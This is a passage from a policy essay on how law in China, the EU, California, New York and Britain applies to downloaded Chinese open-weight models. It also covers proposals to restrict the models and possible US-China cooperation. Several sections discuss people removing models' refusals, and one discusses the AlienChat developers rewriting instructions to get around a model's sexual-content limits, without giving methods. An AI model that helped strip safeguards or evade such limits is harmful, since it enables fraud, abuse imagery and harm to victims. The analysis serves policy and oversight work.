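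In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says the framework isn't compulsory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. A Chinese company would therefore be unwise to ignore its recommendations. A person in another country who has already downloaded GLM-5.3 isn't subject to such a regulator.

#### Liability for a modified copy

Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software. If a fraudster removed a Chinese model's refusals and used it to cheat a pensioner in Shanghai, the developer would be liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as AI becomes more autonomous.

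A court might find a developer at fault for ignoring clear evidence of danger before release. It is less clear whether a developer is at fault merely for knowing that someone would remove the model's refusals, since that is true of every open-weight release. Tse and colleagues consider responsibility for harmful modifications unsettled internationally as well.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

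The EU AI Act applies to companies outside Europe that put a model on the EU market, even free of charge. It exempts developers of open-source models from some transparency duties, such as providing technical documentation to regulators, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The exemption also requires a free and open-source licence, so Kimi K3 might not qualify, because its licence makes large hosts sign a separate agreement.

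The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each token of training text and each weight the model uses to process it. Alibaba's largest open-weight Qwen3 model, from April 2025, uses 22 billion weights at a time and learned from 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴

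That is about half the threshold. The estimate leaves out later training, and the best Chinese models of late 2026 are much bigger, so some of them probably exceed the threshold.

Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes assessments before a model reaches the market and monitoring throughout its life. The assessments suit open-weight models well, because the developer can still decide not to release the weights, but the monitoring can't cover private copies. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model. Alibaba could obey by deleting its download page, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

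#### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies a model can take on the developer's duties. According to Tse and colleagues, this depends on whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

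Very few people who remove refusals would come close to using a third of the compute that went into the original training. For Qwen3, a third is equivalent to processing 12 trillion tokens. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, or one forty-thousandth of that, and removing refusals usually takes far less. The threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that stripping the safeguards from a dangerous model significantly changes its systemic risk. Even then, an anonymous uploader is unlikely to file a safety report with the EU. The rule is more useful against a company that heavily retrains a Chinese model and sells the result.

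### Chinese developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Qwen3 used about a twentieth of the California threshold, by the estimate above. A later Chinese model could exceed it, and the law does not exempt foreign developers or open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes giving other people a model to use, modify or copy, which fits an open-weight release fairly well.

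A covered developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Alibaba's revenue is well above that threshold, but a start-up with an equally dangerous model might fall below it and not have to publish a framework.

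New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A model downloaded to a laptop in Brooklyn is arguably operating in New York, but nobody has tested whether that would make the Act apply to a developer in Hangzhou.

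Enforcement would be easier against Alibaba, which does business in the United States, than against a company with no American assets. Even full compliance would mainly produce information, but that would be an improvement because Chinese developers publish few safety results. A company running a downloaded copy could use it to choose its own filters. Neither law gives a state the power to approve releases in advance.

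### Hosts, platforms and companion apps

Platforms have clearer duties, but these concern images more than models. The Take It Down Act gives platforms that host user content 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the subject's consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies from their service. These duties cover realistic AI-generated images, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces them.

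If someone uploads a model customised to reproduce a woman's face, along with a sexual sample picture of her, she can demand that a covered site remove the picture. The Act gives her no similar right over the model, which isn't itself an image. Other people could keep downloading the model and making new images, and she would have to report each one wherever it appeared.

European law covers more kinds of content but sets less exact deadlines. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to decide on those reports promptly, but it sets no 48-hour limit. It defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, which could include a model file if possessing or supplying the file is a crime. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it. These duties can get a public download taken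 down, but they don't remove copies that people have already saved.

#### The AlienChat case

Companies that run a model can face criminal charges for its output. The two developers of the Shanghai companion app AlienChat were convicted in September 2025. The court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, and a higher court heard their appeal in January 2026.

The developers hadn't trained the underlying language model. The first court found that they had rewritten the app's instructions to get around the model's limits on sexual content, and it treated the resulting conversations as obscene material produced for profit. The defence argued that the developers hadn't meant to produce pornography, because users wrote half of each conversation and read it in private.

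The case is a strong warning to anyone in China who runs a companion app on an open-weight model, because the app's operator was punished even though someone else made the model. It is much less informative about people who run such a model at home without customers or profit. It also depends on China's broad ban on pornography, so it is a poor guide to the law elsewhere.

### People who modify or use a model

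Ordinary criminal law applies whichever tool an offender uses, so breaking into a company's network is a crime with GLM-5.3, Claude or no AI at all. The laws in the table don't make it a crime just to remove a text model's refusals, so police usually have to wait for evidence of another offence.

Child sexual abuse material is the main exception. In England and Wales, the offence created in 2026 covers making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce such material, with a maximum sentence of five years. Because possession is a crime, the law applies to copies already on people's computers. Police still have to find the computer, but once they seize it, they can charge its owner over the model file even if they find no images.

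American law concentrates on the images. It is a federal crime to make or share sexual images of a real, identifiable child, including altered ones. Images of imaginary children must be obscene to be illegal, which leaves more room for doubt. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-made images of children at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects private possession of obscene material. Charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. If other courts agree with the judge, it will be harder to prosecute someone who makes images of imaginary children on a private machine and never shares them.

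For images of adults, the Take It Down Act also covers threats to publish, but unlike the law in England and Wales, it doesn't punish making an image in private. This difference matters most for downloaded models, since an offender can use one to make the image without any company knowing, and the victim may not find out until the offender shares it.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

American proposals respond to two separate worries. The first is that Chinese models could harm the businesses that use them, through hidden flaws, political bias or dependence on a rival country. The second is that criminals could use the models to harm others. A measure that deals with the first may do nothing about the second.

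#### The House report

The Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using the models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs accept that the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise, but they call the trend towards using them a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

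If Congress followed this advice, a federal contractor that had downloaded Qwen would have to stop using it for its federal work. The measure could therefore limit the use of existing copies, but only by people who obey procurement rules, not by criminals such as ransomware gangs.

The ban would also need a rule for models built on other models. South Korean developers, for example, often start from a Chinese model, and the record of that origin can be lost. A contractor could buy a Korean product without knowing that it was partly Qwen. A strict ban would require a reliable way to trace a model's origins, while a loose one would be easy to avoid by renaming the model.

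In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China specialist Samm Sacks argues instead that the risk to users depends on who owns and operates the server. This is a good answer to the fear that data will go to China, because a hospital that runs Kimi on its own machines sends nothing to Moonshot, but it doesn't address hidden flaws in the weights. Misuse is more worrying on a private server.

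#### Testing, and pressure on developers

CNAS wants the US government to build up evidence about the risks of Chinese open-weight models, rather than ban them or do nothing. It points out that CAISI published five reports on the models between January 2025 and August 2026. Other American proposals include classified attack tests at the Department of Energy and testing standards for cloud companies that host the models.

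Testing can make existing copies somewhat safer to use. If CAISI finds that a model is easy to hijack, a business can add protections or switch to another model. Defenders can also learn which kinds of attack to prepare for. But testing does not change what a criminal's copy can do. A detailed public report could also help criminals choose a model, so some results may need to stay secret.

CNAS also wants the US government to slow Chinese developers by acting against chip smuggling, the use of data centres abroad, and distillation of American models. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, which concerns the use of data centres abroad. Semafor reports that the United States has also threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies and that Beijing has promised to retaliate. Such pressure could delay the next generation of Chinese models and give defenders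 more time, but it would not affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can already download and train further.

If a shortage of chips encourages open release, as Webster suggests, tighter controls might leave China with weaker models but also give its companies more reason to publish them.

Hedlin's alternative, building safer American open-weight models, avoids that problem and would give businesses something to switch to. But people who want a model for crime would have little reason to switch.

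#### Cooperation with Beijing

The Chinese government has more power over the next Chinese release than any American agency, and its support for open weights may not last. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warned that this support was not guaranteed to continue. In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), the policy researcher Mark Witzke said that China may decide, as the United States has, that some models are too dangerous to release, especially openly. President Xi endorsed openness in a July 2026 speech, but Webster points out that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable.

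The United States and China have some basis for talks on AI. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that after the September summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with a meeting due by November. Xi called for joint efforts to prevent misuse. Neither government agreed to slow development, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

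China and the United States could agree on open weights without agreeing to a general slowdown. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should publish advanced models. The two governments could start by agreeing on which tests a model must pass before release, including tests of copies with their refusals removed. China could add these tests to rules its companies already know how to follow, and the United States could apply the same standard to its own open-weight developers. That would make it harder for either side to dismiss the tests as a way of holding back a competitor.

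Such a standard would cover only future releases. The incident channel might be more useful for copies already in circulation. If investigators in one country found that criminals were using a particular modified model, they could warn the other government, which could ask hosts and model-sharing sites under its control to remove it. Private copies would remain, but new copies would be harder to find.
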